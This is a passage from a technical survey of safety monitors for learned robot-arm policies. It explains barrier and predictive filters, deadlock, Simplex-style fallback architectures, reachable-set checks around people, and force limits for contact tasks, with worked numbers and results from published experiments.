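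The theory predicts this difference. If model errors can disturb a joint's acceleration by up to δ, its speed can exceed the limit by up to δ/λ. With λ = 10, an error of 1 radian per second squared could push the speed up to 0.1 radians per second over the limit. Engineers can compensate by setting the limit lower, provided they know how large the error can be. The evidence for arms is still limited, since the Kinova tests covered only reaching, with no obstacles or contact.

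### Reshaping the space of commands

ATACOM, short for acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold, does not search for a nearest command. It changes what the policy's commands mean, so that every command produces a permitted motion. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, placed it beneath large general-purpose policies. The command that reaches the robot is

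a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a_policy

where s is the robot's state. An extra variable for each limit records how much room is left, and this turns the permitted states into a surface. The matrix B(s) converts the policy's command into motion along that surface. The drift term compensates for changes that would happen without any command, and the error term pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it over a limit. All three depend on the state, so the layer recalculates them more often than the policy acts, for example at 60 Hz beneath a 15 Hz policy.

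Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a Franka arm driven by π0, a VLA they had fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations. The arm had to pick up fruit or balls and put them in a box, with obstacles on the table in the harder versions. All runs with the layer were safe, while without it the arm often hit the table or knocked things over. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average with the layer and 23 without. On the easiest task, the layer raised the success rate because keeping the gripper off the table improved its grasp.

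*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier air-hockey test on a physical robot, in which training on safe expert play did not by itself make a policy called Octo safe. Octo broke the limits more as training continued, but with ATACOM it stayed within them at every stage of training.

ATACOM needs a model of how commands move the robot, and limits written as smooth, known formulas. In the table-top tests, the team drew the boxes around obstacles by hand. For most tasks of this kind, a model of the arm's geometry is enough. But if that model treats joint speeds as instantly adjustable, ATACOM has the same braking problem as the simple barrier filter, so a fast arm needs a model that includes acceleration.

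### Planning a stop before accepting a command

The predictive safety filters mentioned in the previous section need no braking formula, because they plan the stop itself. In each step, such a filter solves an optimization problem over a sequence of future commands u₀, u₁, and so on:

minimize ‖u₀ − u_policy‖, subject to three conditions:

- each predicted state follows from the one before according to the robot's model
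- every predicted state and command is within its limits
- the final state is in a small invariant set, such as the arm at rest and clear of obstacles

The filter sends only u₀ to the robot and solves the problem again at the next step. If the policy's command can start a safe sequence, the filter passes the command on unchanged.

For the tool 100 mm from the wall, the filter would accept 0.5 m/s, because stopping takes only 87.5 mm, and would refuse 1.0 m/s, without anyone having to tune α. The plan must be long enough to include the whole stop, which takes 0.3 seconds from 0.5 m/s, including the delay. A shorter plan would not make the filter unsafe, but it would limit speed. A filter that plans only 0.2 seconds ahead would allow no more than 0.3 m/s, however far away the wall was.

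In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) added a rule for steps in which the filter finds no new plan. The filter follows the rest of its previous plan until the system reaches the invariant set, where a simple controller can hold it. To allow for an imperfect model, they tightened the limits progressively along the plan, since predictions get less certain further ahead. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), they warned that even small departures from the assumed model can make the filter fail, and added a second optimization that steers the system back towards states where the filter works.

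The choice between a barrier filter and a predictive one is largely a tradeoff between design effort and run-time computation. A barrier filter takes little computation to run, but someone must first find a valid h, which is difficult for a complicated robot. A predictive filter doesn't need h, but it takes more computation at each step. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the predictive filter's optimization problem is a QP only if the robot's model and limits are linear. An arm's dynamics are nonlinear, so the problem is of a harder type and the solver may not finish in time.

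### Filtering a whole action chunk

Most VLAs issue chunks, and a monitor that corrects each action separately can spoil the plan that connects them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, point out that a barrier filter working action by action may overreact to small local changes and make the arm jitter. They filter the entire chunk in one optimization. It penalizes departures from the policy's actions and also abrupt changes between successive corrected actions. The barrier condition applies at every step k of the chunk:

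h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(k) − ξ(k)

Here h is the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. If γ is 0.2 and h starts at 100 mm, h may fall as far as 80 mm after one action and 64 mm after two. The slack term ξ lets the program break the condition, with a penalty for doing so. The program can therefore always return an answer, but the barrier is no longer a hard limit, and engineers who need one have to enforce it elsewhere.

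Cui and colleagues tried the filter on a physical arm driven by π0. The arm had to move a bowl to a plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. It knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around the bottle with the filter on. This was a single scenario, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

Another option is to treat the chunk as a path. *VLPSA* (2026) joins the chunk's waypoints with straight lines and has a faster barrier filter follow the resulting trajectory. If the filter corrected each action separately, errors could build up and make the arm drift from the VLA's planned motion. Some experimental evidence supports keeping chunks together. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a monitor that computes one smooth trajectory through a chunk with a version that handles each action separately. Across three simulated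 tasks, the smooth trajectory raised average success from 41% to 69% under one safety rule and from 44% to 72% under another. This monitor brakes along the path and does not push the arm off it, so the size of the benefit may differ for barrier filters.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the correction earlier still, during generation. Some VLAs generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds. In each round, the method checks the barrier condition along the whole predicted path and makes the smallest correction that restores it, so later rounds can adapt the rest of the chunk. This weakens the separation between monitor and policy, because the correction happens inside the policy, which nobody can verify. A separate check on the finished chunk would still be worthwhile.

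### Deadlock

A filter that always picks the nearest permitted command can stop the arm before it reaches its goal. For example, a round post with a radius of 50 mm might stand between the tool and a goal 100 mm beyond the post's centre. If the tool, the centre and the goal are in line and the policy always commands motion straight towards the goal, the commanded velocity has no sideways component for the filter to preserve. The permitted speed towards the post falls as the tool gets closer, and at the surface the nearest permitted velocity is zero. The arm is safe there, but it stays stuck because the policy keeps commanding the same motion.

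In this example, a small nudge would free the tool. If the tool sits 5 degrees around the post from the line, about 6% of the requested speed is sideways, and the tool slides away from the line, slowly at first.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a nudge does not always free a stuck system. Their controller descends a bowl-shaped function V, called a control Lyapunov function, whose lowest point is the goal. In their example, V = ½(6x² + y²), the goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3).

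A policy that descends this bowl would command the velocity (−6x, −y), which corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as errors in y. At (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal, the command points straight at the obstacle's centre and the filter reduces it to zero, so the robot is stuck. If something pushes the robot sideways by a small distance e, the obstacle's curve deflects the command outwards, adding a sideways speed of 3e away from the deadlock. The policy's own correction is 6e in the opposite direction, so the robot returns to where it was stuck. In general, the deadlock is stable if V's contour line bends more sharply at that point than the obstacle does. In Reis and colleagues' simulations, even a robot starting at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached the goal.

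Tuning does not remove these points. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved that a filter that picks the closest command creates them only on the boundary of the safe set, and that their positions do not depend on α or on which valid h describes that set. For a robot moving in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, at least one such point always exists. If there is only one, it is unstable, like the one behind the post. The example above has three, the stable one at the top and an unstable one on either side. The theorem assumes that the unfiltered controller always reaches its goal, which nobody can establish for most learned policies.

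Some proposed remedies alter the controller. Reis and colleagues rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle, so the request no longer points straight into it. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the QP and shows how to choose its parameters so that unwanted stopping points disappear or stay close to the goal. Both remedies need a function like V, which a learned policy does not come with.

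Other remedies work on the filter's output and suit a learned policy better. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a velocity along the obstacle's surface while keeping the barrier condition, which can get a robot out of a hollow in a concave obstacle. But a sideways push can also keep the robot moving close to the obstacle without ever getting away from it, which *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) calls dysfunctional circulation. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) adds a second constraint, based on where the unfiltered policy would take the robot next. At a deadlock, that predicted path enters the obstacle, so standing still no longer satisfies the filter, and the filter has to steer the robot around the obstacle.

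Most of this work concerns mobile robots or points moving in a plane. An arm has more ways around an obstacle, but also more parts that can get stuck. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) found that modelling a robot's exact shape introduced new kinds of deadlock, and concludes that deadlocks are inevitable for a filter that considers only the robot's immediate surroundings. It recommends combining such a filter with a planner that considers the whole route. A deadlock is easy to detect because the policy keeps outputting motion commands while the filtered command stays near zero. If this lasts a second or two, the monitor can discard the chunk and call a planner, or stop the arm and alert an operator.

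## Rejecting a motion that has no verified stop

Clipping works poorly when every nearby command is also unsafe, or when the nearest safe command takes the arm far from the policy's planned motion. The monitor can instead reject the command and run a fallback. The fallback has to work from the arm's current pose and speed, so the monitor must have a verified fallback ready before it rejects a command.

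### The Simplex architecture

The oldest version of this idea comes from Lui Sha and colleagues. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarizes Sha's 2001 paper on the Simplex architecture as a way to switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. As a simple analogy, suppose a fast, unproven program sorts a list and a short program checks the order. If the order is wrong, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. A robot cannot undo a motion, so its check has to predict the result before the robot moves.

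*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise version of this rule for robots. Every Δ seconds, a decision module chooses between the unverified controller (here, the learned policy) and a verified backup. It switches to the backup if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. The check covers 2Δ because the next check is Δ away and the backup may need up to another Δ to take over. The only information the module requires about the policy is the range of commands the policy can output.

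For the tool approaching a wall in the previous sections, the safe set contains every state from which braking at 2 m/s² stops the tool in time. Suppose Δ is 50 ms, the tool is moving at 0.5 m/s, and the brakes act as soon as the backup takes over. In the worst case, the policy accelerates the tool at 2 m/s² for the full 2Δ, or 100 ms. The tool covers 60 mm, reaches 0.7 m/s, and needs another 122.5 mm to stop. The module therefore has to switch 182.5 mm from the wall, although braking from 0.5 m/s takes only 62.5 mm. If the module checks every millisecond, it can switch as late as 64.5 mm from the wall.

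From any state in the safe set, the backup must keep the robot in that set indefinitely. To let the policy take over again, the backup must also bring the robot into a smaller set, from which no command can cause harm within 2Δ. Without a gap between the two sets, control could switch back and forth between the policy and the backup at the boundary.

Desai and colleagues tested the framework on drones, with known, fixed obstacles and no wind. The first condition is harder to meet for an arm that works near people. Whether braking is safe depends on where the people are, so nobody can prove in advance that one fixed backup will work in every arrangement.

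### Checking each backup while the robot runs

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to prove that the backup controller is safe. The backup controller can be as unreliable as the policy, because the decision module checks each of the backup's plans.

At each step, the policy proposes one command, and the backup controller appends more to make a sequence that should end safely. The decision module then simulates the sequence or, if the model is uncertain, computes every state the sequence could lead to. It accepts the sequence only if the robot stays within its limits throughout and would still do so if it repeated the last command forever. For an arm, that last command is usually to hold still.

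The module replaces its stored sequence with each new one it accepts and sends the new sequence's first command to the robot. If it rejects a sequence, it continues with the stored one, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter does. It does the same if either controller crashes or the check takes too long, so a late result reduces performance without making the robot less safe.

Mehmood and colleagues showed this with simulated F-16 aircraft and a collision-avoidance system made of neural networks. In one three-aircraft case, the original system let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, even though neither controller was reliable.

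A module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the module never overrides the policy. Every command from the policy must allow a safe continuation, the backup controller must find one whenever it exists, and the module must verify that it is safe. Real components don't fully meet these conditions, so the module also rejects some harmless commands.

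### The argument by induction

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a simulated arm beside a person. Its monitor works with an intended motion, which follows the policy's command, and a failsafe motion, which brings the arm to a complete stop.

The arm starts at rest, where staying still is already a failsafe motion. Suppose that at the start of a time step, the monitor has a verified failsafe motion that the arm could begin at once. The monitor constructs a candidate from one time step of the intended motion followed by a new failsafe motion. If the whole candidate passes the check, the arm carries out the intended step and the monitor stores the new failsafe motion. If any part fails, the arm begins the old failsafe motion. In both cases the monitor still has a verified way to stop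 when the step ends, so the same argument applies to every later step.

This argument holds regardless of how good the policy is, provided the monitor finishes checking each candidate before the arm reaches the point where that candidate begins. Thumm and Althoff give typical rates of 250 Hz for the monitor and 5 Hz for the policy, so the monitor can run 50 checks during a single action. The intended motion stays within gentle acceleration limits, while the failsafe motion may brake as hard as the joints allow.

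The arm does not always come to a full stop after a rejection. While it brakes, the monitor keeps testing candidates that resume the intended motion for one step and then stop. As soon as one passes, the arm speeds up again. If someone reaches briefly across its path, the arm may slow for a moment without stopping.

### Where the arm and the person could be

The induction shows that the arm always has a verified stop, but verifying each stop requires predicting where a person will be while the arm is stopping. Thumm and Althoff compute reachable sets for the whole stop, assuming a maximum speed for every part of the person's body.

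For a hand, the set is roughly a growing sphere with radius

r(t) = e + v_max(t + τ)

where e is the measurement error, τ the sensor delay and v_max the assumed top speed. With an error of 10 mm, a delay of 20 ms and a top speed of 1.6 m/s, the radius reaches 36 cm during a stop that takes 0.2 seconds. At 2 m/s, the speed Thumm and Althoff used, it reaches 45 cm.

The monitor encloses each moving link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because computers can test capsules for overlap quickly. It can enlarge the capsules in case the arm strays from its path. A candidate motion passes if no capsule around the arm touches one around the person at any time before the arm stops.

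Both sets are larger than necessary. A hand can move in only one direction at a time, but its sphere grows in every direction, so the arm often brakes for a collision that would not have happened. As long as the assumptions about speed, sensing and tracking hold, the arm will not fail to brake for a real collision. Frequent checks limit the unnecessary braking, because each new measurement shrinks the sphere back to the size set by sensing error and delay.

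*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* measured how much this caution reduces a robot's motion. The study recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing other table-top jobs, then simulated an arm working beside them. An arm that stopped whenever anyone was within 1.17 m of its base covered 7% of the motion it would have completed without a monitor. It covered 59% when the monitor used reachable sets instead, and 93% when the monitor also allowed sufficiently gentle contact.

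### RAIL: stopping a policy that plans in chunks

In Thumm and Althoff's work, the arm moved towards one goal position at a time. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to policies that learn from demonstrations and issue actions in chunks. While the arm carries out one chunk of 8 or 16 actions, RAIL checks the next. It checks for collisions using a volume that contains the whole arm throughout the motion, since an arm can hit something between two collision-free poses. It then searches for a stopping manoeuvre from the end of the chunk. If the collision check fails or RAIL finds no stopping manoeuvre, the arm follows its previous backup plan.

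Jung and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on a simulated task in which an arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, and the other was ACT, which is based on a transformer.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
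| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The unfiltered policies sometimes succeeded by pushing the clutter aside, which counted as a collision. RAIL prevented all collisions, so every task completed with it was completed safely. RAIL raised the safe success rate of the diffusion policy but slightly lowered that of ACT. Across eight trained versions of each policy at each group length, the change ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16. The diffusion policy also needed almost twice as many steps with RAIL, because RAIL kept rejecting its plans.

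Jung and colleagues also ran RAIL on a physical Franka arm, which moved an object among wine glasses without violating the safety limits. Each plan took about 0.42 seconds to compute. That is acceptable for stationary glasses, but a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 67 cm in that time.

### Braking along the intended path

Even a safe backup plan can cause problems if it leaves the intended path. It may put the arm in a pose that never appeared in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to continue the task from there. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. To avoid it, Römer and colleagues designed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), the monitor mentioned in the previous section, which brakes along the policy's own path.

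The method works as follows:

1. The policy receives camera images and joint angles and outputs a chunk of joint movements. Römer and colleagues left out explicit velocity readings, so that a slow or stationary arm would not look unfamiliar to the policy.
2. PACS adds up the first few movements to get a series of waypoints. On the physical robot it used six movements, about 0.2 seconds of motion at the policy's normal pace.
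3. It computes the fastest smooth trajectory through the waypoints that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 ms.
4. At up to 1,000 times a second, it combines the next small step along the trajectory with a stop on the same path, and checks the combination against the reachable sets of the person and any moving objects.
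5. If the check succeeds, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last verified stop until a new check succeeds.
6. When the arm has finished this part of the chunk, the policy receives a new image and the process starts again.

One check takes about 0.2 ms, which fits easily into a 1 ms control cycle.

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks, with a ball moving around the table as an obstacle. They ran each method 100 times per task. One version of PACS prohibited all contact with the ball while the arm was moving, and the other allowed contact below an energy limit.

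| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Joint-space controller, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The PACS filter itself changed average success by only one or two percentage points. Almost all of the drop from 91% to about 70% was already there with the filter off. The policy produced gripper movements, while PACS needs joint movements, and Römer and colleagues think that small errors in the conversion caused most of the drop. The effect was largest in Square, which involves fitting a nut over a peg. The barrier filter used the same conversion, so its 4% success is also best compared with 70%.

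The tests on a physical Franka arm avoided this problem because the policies output joint movements directly. In the first task, the arm sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. In the second, a handover, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the third it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each setting had 30 runs. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, also attempted the handover.

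| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success with PACS | Time steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

The success rates differ by at most one run in 30. There were no violations with PACS, whereas every unfiltered run had some. A violation means that the reachable sets overlapped while the arm had more energy than the task allowed, even if the arm hit no one. PACS uses the same criterion to decide whether to brake, so the absence of violations shows that the filter worked as designed but does not show that its assumptions about people were correct.

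In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier filter, which succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 24 for PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show the barrier filter pushing the arm into areas outside the training data, where the policy often failed to recover. This supports staying on the path, although the test covered only one barrier filter and one physical task. Engineers could also train the policy to cope with such pushes, but PACS works with a policy that is already trained.

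### When stopping is not safe

The induction requires a state in which the robot can safely remain, which need not be a complete stop. For most arms, engineers assume that standing still is such a state. The aircraft in Mehmood and colleagues' work could not stop in mid-air, so the initial backup plan was for them to fly in circles that never crossed. Some arms also need a final state other than standing still.

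The type of stop matters even for an ordinary arm. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the three categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, while category 2 leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that an arm stays on its programmed path in a category 1 stop but may leave it in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. PACS verifies only a stop along the path, so the arm may enter space that PACS never checked if a fault triggers a category 0 stop.

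If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, stopping may keep it pinned. A rule against all contact should prevent this, but it can fail if the sensors miss the hand, and some tasks permit contact. Letting the arm go limp may not free the hand either. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compared reactions on a robot whose platform is held by several linked legs. When the robot only compensated for its own weight, the contact continued, and pulling back ended it fastest. *SafePR* (2025) found that higher contact forces made a clamp take longer to release.

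Cutting a robot's power can make it harder to free someone trapped by the arm. *Freeing a person caught by the robot*, a section of a Yamaha manual, explains that the brakes lock some axes after an emergency stop, so a rescuer must release the brakes before pushing the arm away. A vertical axis may then slide down. ABB's *Emergency safety information* warns that the weight of a released arm can increase the pressure on the person. When the arm has clamped someone, a short retreat is a better failsafe motion, but the monitor must check the retreat too because someone else may be standing on the other side.

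*Physical AI* points out that cutting power can release a load. A powered stop can also be too abrupt. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5 degrees. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 22 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the monitor has to start the gentler stop earlier.

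Holding a load indefinitely may not be safe either. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems compliant while they operate, recommends setting a load down at the nearest safe point before reducing the system's authority further. It makes an exception for breaches of hard safety limits, which may require an immediate stop.

A soldering iron that stops on a circuit board is stationary and within its position limits, but it continues to heat the board. Switching off the heater helps only slowly because the tip stays hot. The failsafe motion should therefore lift the tool clear before stopping. This requires free space above the board whenever the tip is touching it, so the monitor has to check that space at every step.

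**A robot that has to balance.** A humanoid falls over if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore defines the safe state after a stop as standing in balance. Reaching that state takes an active controller, which can fail if the robot is already leaning too far. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated stops from many states and trained a neural network to predict which would succeed. Their monitor starts a stop when the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, which lets it act before the robot can no longer stop safely. However, the induction no longer gives a guarantee, because the network can classify an unsafe state as safe.

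### Getting around a fixed obstacle

Braking works well around people partly because they usually move away, whereas a fixed obstacle such as a camera mast stays in place. If the policy's path goes through the mast, a filter like PACS can stop the arm in front of it, but every attempt to continue will fail because the filter keeps the arm on that path. A barrier filter might steer the arm around the mast. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work.

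Sampling a new chunk sometimes solves the problem. A diffusion policy starts from different random noise each time, so it may propose a different route from the same pose. In one of Jung and colleagues' simulations, the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans to move through a narrow gap before it produced one that RAIL could accept. Repeated sampling is slow, and it doesn't work if every route the policy has learned goes through the obstacle.

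A more dependable solution is to give the monitor other routes to choose from. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes reachability-based trajectory design, which computes in advance where the robot could go while following any of a family of trajectories, each ending in a stop. While the robot is running, a planner can search for a trajectory that passes the mast. If none is safe, the robot completes its previous trajectory and stops. The detour may still take the arm into poses that the policy's training data doesn't cover, so the planner should return the arm to a pose the data does cover before the policy resumes control.

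## Limiting force when contact is the task

A keep-out zone around a socket also blocks the plug, and one around a part blocks the gripper that has to grasp it. A tighter position limit works little better, because a good insertion and one that bends a pin can differ by only a fraction of a millimetre in position, even though they differ clearly in force.

The force that a position command causes depends on whether the arm touches something and how stiff both are, so the monitor cannot check force from the command alone, as it can position. Suppose the policy commands a point 10 mm below the surface of an object. A stiff arm that yields 1 mm for every 100 N would press on a rigid block with 1,000 N. An arm that yields 1 mm for every 2 N would press on the same block with 20 N, or on foam that yields 1 mm per newton with about 7 N. In empty space, the same command would cause no contact force.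 The monitor can therefore limit only the quantities it controls, and engineers have to work out what forces could result.

Learned policies need such a bound. *PAC-ACT* (2026) measured contact forces for several policies over the same 50 randomized starts. The median force was 8.35 N for π0.5, a VLA, and 6.76 N for a diffusion policy, but the force exceeded 60 N at least once in 88% of the VLA's episodes and 56% of the diffusion policy's. Readings above 60 N made up only 5.1% and 2.0% of the total, so an average would hide them. The policies had no force sensing, and the study suggests that small fluctuations in the generated actions may have caused the peaks.

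### The arm as a spring

The usual remedy is the spring-like impedance controller from the first section. Leaving out corrections for the arm's own dynamics, the force it asks for is

F = k_p·e + k_d·ė

where e is the gap between the target and the gripper, ė is the rate at which the gap changes, k_p is the stiffness and k_d the damping.

Choosing the stiffness is a compromise. *SERL* (Luo, Hu et al., 2024), a software package for training policies on physical robots, gives the example of inserting a component into a circuit board. A controller that is too stiff may bend the pins, and one that is too soft is slow to move the part into position. Low stiffness alone doesn't limit the force, because the force also depends on how far the target is beyond the surface. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a target 100 mm inside a table produces 200 N.

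Luo and colleagues therefore limit the gap. If the target is more than a distance Δ from the gripper, the controller replaces it with a point Δ away before computing the force. This gives

|F| ≤ k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

where f is the number of control cycles per second. The first term is the spring at its greatest permitted stretch. For the second, the most the gap can change in one cycle is from −Δ to +Δ. That is a change of 2Δ in a time of 1/f, or a rate of 2Δf.

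For example, with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a damping of 89 N·s/m, a Δ of 10 mm and a 1 kHz loop, the spring term is 20 N and the damping term is 1,780 N. The proved bound is therefore 1,800 N, which is far too high to protect a connector.

The bound is loose because it allows the gap to reverse completely within a millisecond, a rate of 20 m/s, and no arm moves that fast. The bound also gets looser as the loop gets faster. At 100 Hz, the damping term would be only 178 N. This effect comes from how the bound is derived, since a faster loop does not make the arm press harder.

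A speed limit gives a more useful bound on force if the damping depends on the arm's measured speed and ignores jumps in the target. The damper then opposes the spring while the arm approaches a surface. Their forces add only when the arm moves away from its target, for instance as it rebounds. In that case, the damper contributes 9 N at 0.1 m/s, for a total of 29 N. If the monitor also holds the speed below 0.25 m/s, the commanded force cannot exceed about 42 N.

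If the controller computes ė from the target as well, a jump in the target can cause a spike. Luo and colleagues smooth the target before it reaches the fast loop. The torque-rate limit described in the first section, about one newton-metre per cycle, would also stop most of a single-cycle spike.

These figures all limit the force the controller requests, but a moving arm can hit harder than that because of its momentum. If an arm with effective mass m (the mass it appears to have at the point of contact) hits a fixed surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is about v√(km). For a 3 kg effective mass moving at 0.1 m/s into a surface that yields 1 mm per 100 N, the peak is about 55 N, even if the motors add no force. A force limit in the controller therefore has to come with a limit on approach speed.

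### Why SERL clips in the fast loop

Luo and colleagues rejected the simpler option of capping the policy's steps at Δ and leaving the controller unchanged, because training would take far too long. A circuit board may tolerate so little force that Δ has to be on the order of micrometres. A policy that takes ten steps a second, each of at most 10 micrometres, would need almost 17 minutes to travel 100 mm.

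In the fast loop, the same limit restricts free movement much less. The controller runs 100 cycles for each command from the policy, and in each cycle it places the clipped target at most Δ ahead of the gripper's current position. In free space, the gripper follows and the target keeps advancing. When the gripper meets a surface and stops, the target stops too, so the force stays bounded however far away the policy's own target is. In Luo and colleagues' plots from a Franka arm, the controller clipped a command to push further into a hard surface but allowed a fast movement through the air.

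The paper gives the condition for unhindered motion as M·Δ ≥ |a|_max, where M is the number of cycles per policy command and |a|_max is the policy's largest step. This is optimistic because it assumes the gripper can close the whole gap Δ in each cycle. If the damping acts on measured speed, the arm stops accelerating when the damper's force equals the spring's, at a speed of k_p·Δ/k_d. With the values above, that speed is 0.22 m/s. Reducing the spring force to 5 N would limit the arm to 0.06 m/s, even in empty space.

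Policies could still learn with the clipped controller. In Luo and colleagues' tests, they succeeded in all 100 trials of each of three tasks: inserting a circuit-board component, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. These success rates are weak evidence about peak forces, however.

Luo and colleagues decided against using a force sensor, though it seems more direct, because such sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate, and because a force threshold does not specify how the robot should move after reaching it.

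### A limit that tightens on contact

*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a force sensor, which avoids the need to slow the arm in free space. A UR3e arm inserts industrial connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. A policy sends commands at 10 Hz, and a 500 Hz loop converts them into forces and limits the force along each axis. The force limit is 30 N in free space and settles at 5 N in contact. The torque limit is 10 newton-metres in free space and settles at 0.5 in contact.

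The limit depends on the measured force F:

F_lim = α(F)·F_max, with α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)·e^(−F/θ)

Here F_max is 30 N, α_min sets how low the limit can fall, and θ sets how quickly it falls. With no contact, α is 1 and the limit is the full 30 N. The limit drops as the measured force rises.

To find where the force settles, Stranghöner and colleagues assume rigid contact and a command that always pushes as hard as the limit allows. The measured force in each step then equals the limit from the previous step, and the force settles when the limit computed from it equals the force itself. For it to settle at 5 N, α(5) must be 5/30, or one sixth. This fixes θ once the engineer has chosen α_min.

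The resting point must also be stable. If the force is slightly too high, the next limit will be slightly too low, and the error has to shrink from step to step. The test is that |α′(5)|·F_max is less than 1, which for this formula works out as

(5 − 30·α_min)/θ < 1

With α_min = 0.10, θ must be 1.92 N and the ratio is 2/1.92 = 1.04, so the test fails. With α_min = 0.12, θ is 1.70 N and the ratio is 1.4/1.70 = 0.82, so the test passes. The boundary is at about α_min = 0.104, so a small change in α_min determines whether the force settles.

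In the idealized model, setting α_min = 0.10 fails the test, and the force never settles but ends up alternating between about 3.9 and 6.6 N. This oscillation might wear a connector or confuse the policy, but it would not produce a runaway force.

The first contact matters more because the sensor reads zero until the plug touches something, so the limit is still 30 N. With α_min = 0.12, the idealized force goes from 30 N to 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0 N, converging on 5 N. A pin that breaks at 10 N would break at the initial 30 N. The arm's momentum adds to the force, as before.

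On the physical arm, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded a 20 N push against a rigid stop 20 times. The force took an average of 0.303 seconds, or about 150 control cycles, to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target. Controller smoothing and sensor noise make the response slower on the real arm than in the model. The settled force had a standard deviation of 0.37 N. Engineers should therefore treat 5 N as the limit for sustained pressing, and choose F_max and the approach speed based on what the part can withstand in the first third of a second.

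The limits apply to each axis separately, so a push along all three at once could settle at 8.7 N rather than 5 N. A disconnected sensor that reads zero would leave the limit at 30 N, whereas Luo and colleagues' clipping doesn't depend on a force sensor.

In return, the arm works faster. When people guided the arm to record demonstrations, every insertion succeeded under the adaptive limit, in 4.5 seconds on average. Under a fixed, SERL-style limit on the gap, 90% succeeded, the average was 5.2 seconds, and the rest ran out of time. The trained policy later completed all 20 test insertions, in 3.5 seconds on average.

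### Two insertion studies from late 2026

SERL and SHaRe-RL both limit the force that the controller requests. Two newer methods rely more on learning or prediction to limit force, and their simulated tests show how often the force exceeds its limit.

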